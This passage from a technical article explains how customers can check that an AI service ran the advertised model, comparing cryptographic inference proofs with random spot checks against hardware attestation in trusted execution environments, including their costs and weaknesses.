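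Proving every answer would be expensive. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, although a proof for 4,096 tokens still costs only about 6 cents. A customer could instead receive the answers first and then demand proofs for a random 1% of them, which would add roughly 40–50% to the provider's computing costs. If the provider had used another model for 10% of its answers, 50 random checks would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing every substitution. The provider could not reroute the chosen requests to the genuine model, because it would already have sent the answers. The customer would have to count a refusal to provide a proof as a failure.

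A proof also does not establish that the committed model is the advertised one. For an open-weight model, anyone can check this by computing Sable's commitment from the published file and comparing it with the provider's. For a private model, the customer learns only that the provider used the model it committed to. The customer still needs independent evaluators to test a service that gives proofs against the same commitment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve in its services.

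### Attested hardware

Attested hardware requires much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The hardware computes hashes of the software loaded there and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published values. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors support this for language models.

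Cai and colleagues point out that the hashes must cover both the weights and the software that runs the model. The software should be open source, because a matching hash is of little use if nobody knows what the program does. For example, the program could forward some requests to a cheaper model. The provider can keep the weights secret and publish only their hash, but customers face the same problem as with a private commitment.

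When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100, the protection reduced throughput by 15% with a single request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The delay before the first token rose by 9% with a single request and by 16% with 64. These figures are for a small model on one processor, so the slowdown could differ for a flagship model that runs on many.

The guarantee holds only if the hardware is secure. Song writes that the customer must trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the hardware's resistance to side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through, for example, timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce a valid report for a model that wasn't running. The provider physically holds the machine, so it has more opportunity to attack the hardware than a remote intruder would. The protection also works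 only on particular chips, and Song notes that these do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

An attestation describes a machine, so it does not by itself identify the source of a particular answer. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise, the provider could show a valid report from one machine and send the request to another. To provide evidence for a later dispute, the protected software would also have to sign each prompt and answer together, with a key that never leaves the protected area. This would work for services that return text without logprobs, including those for flagship models, but only if the provider had set up the system before the disputed answer was generated.
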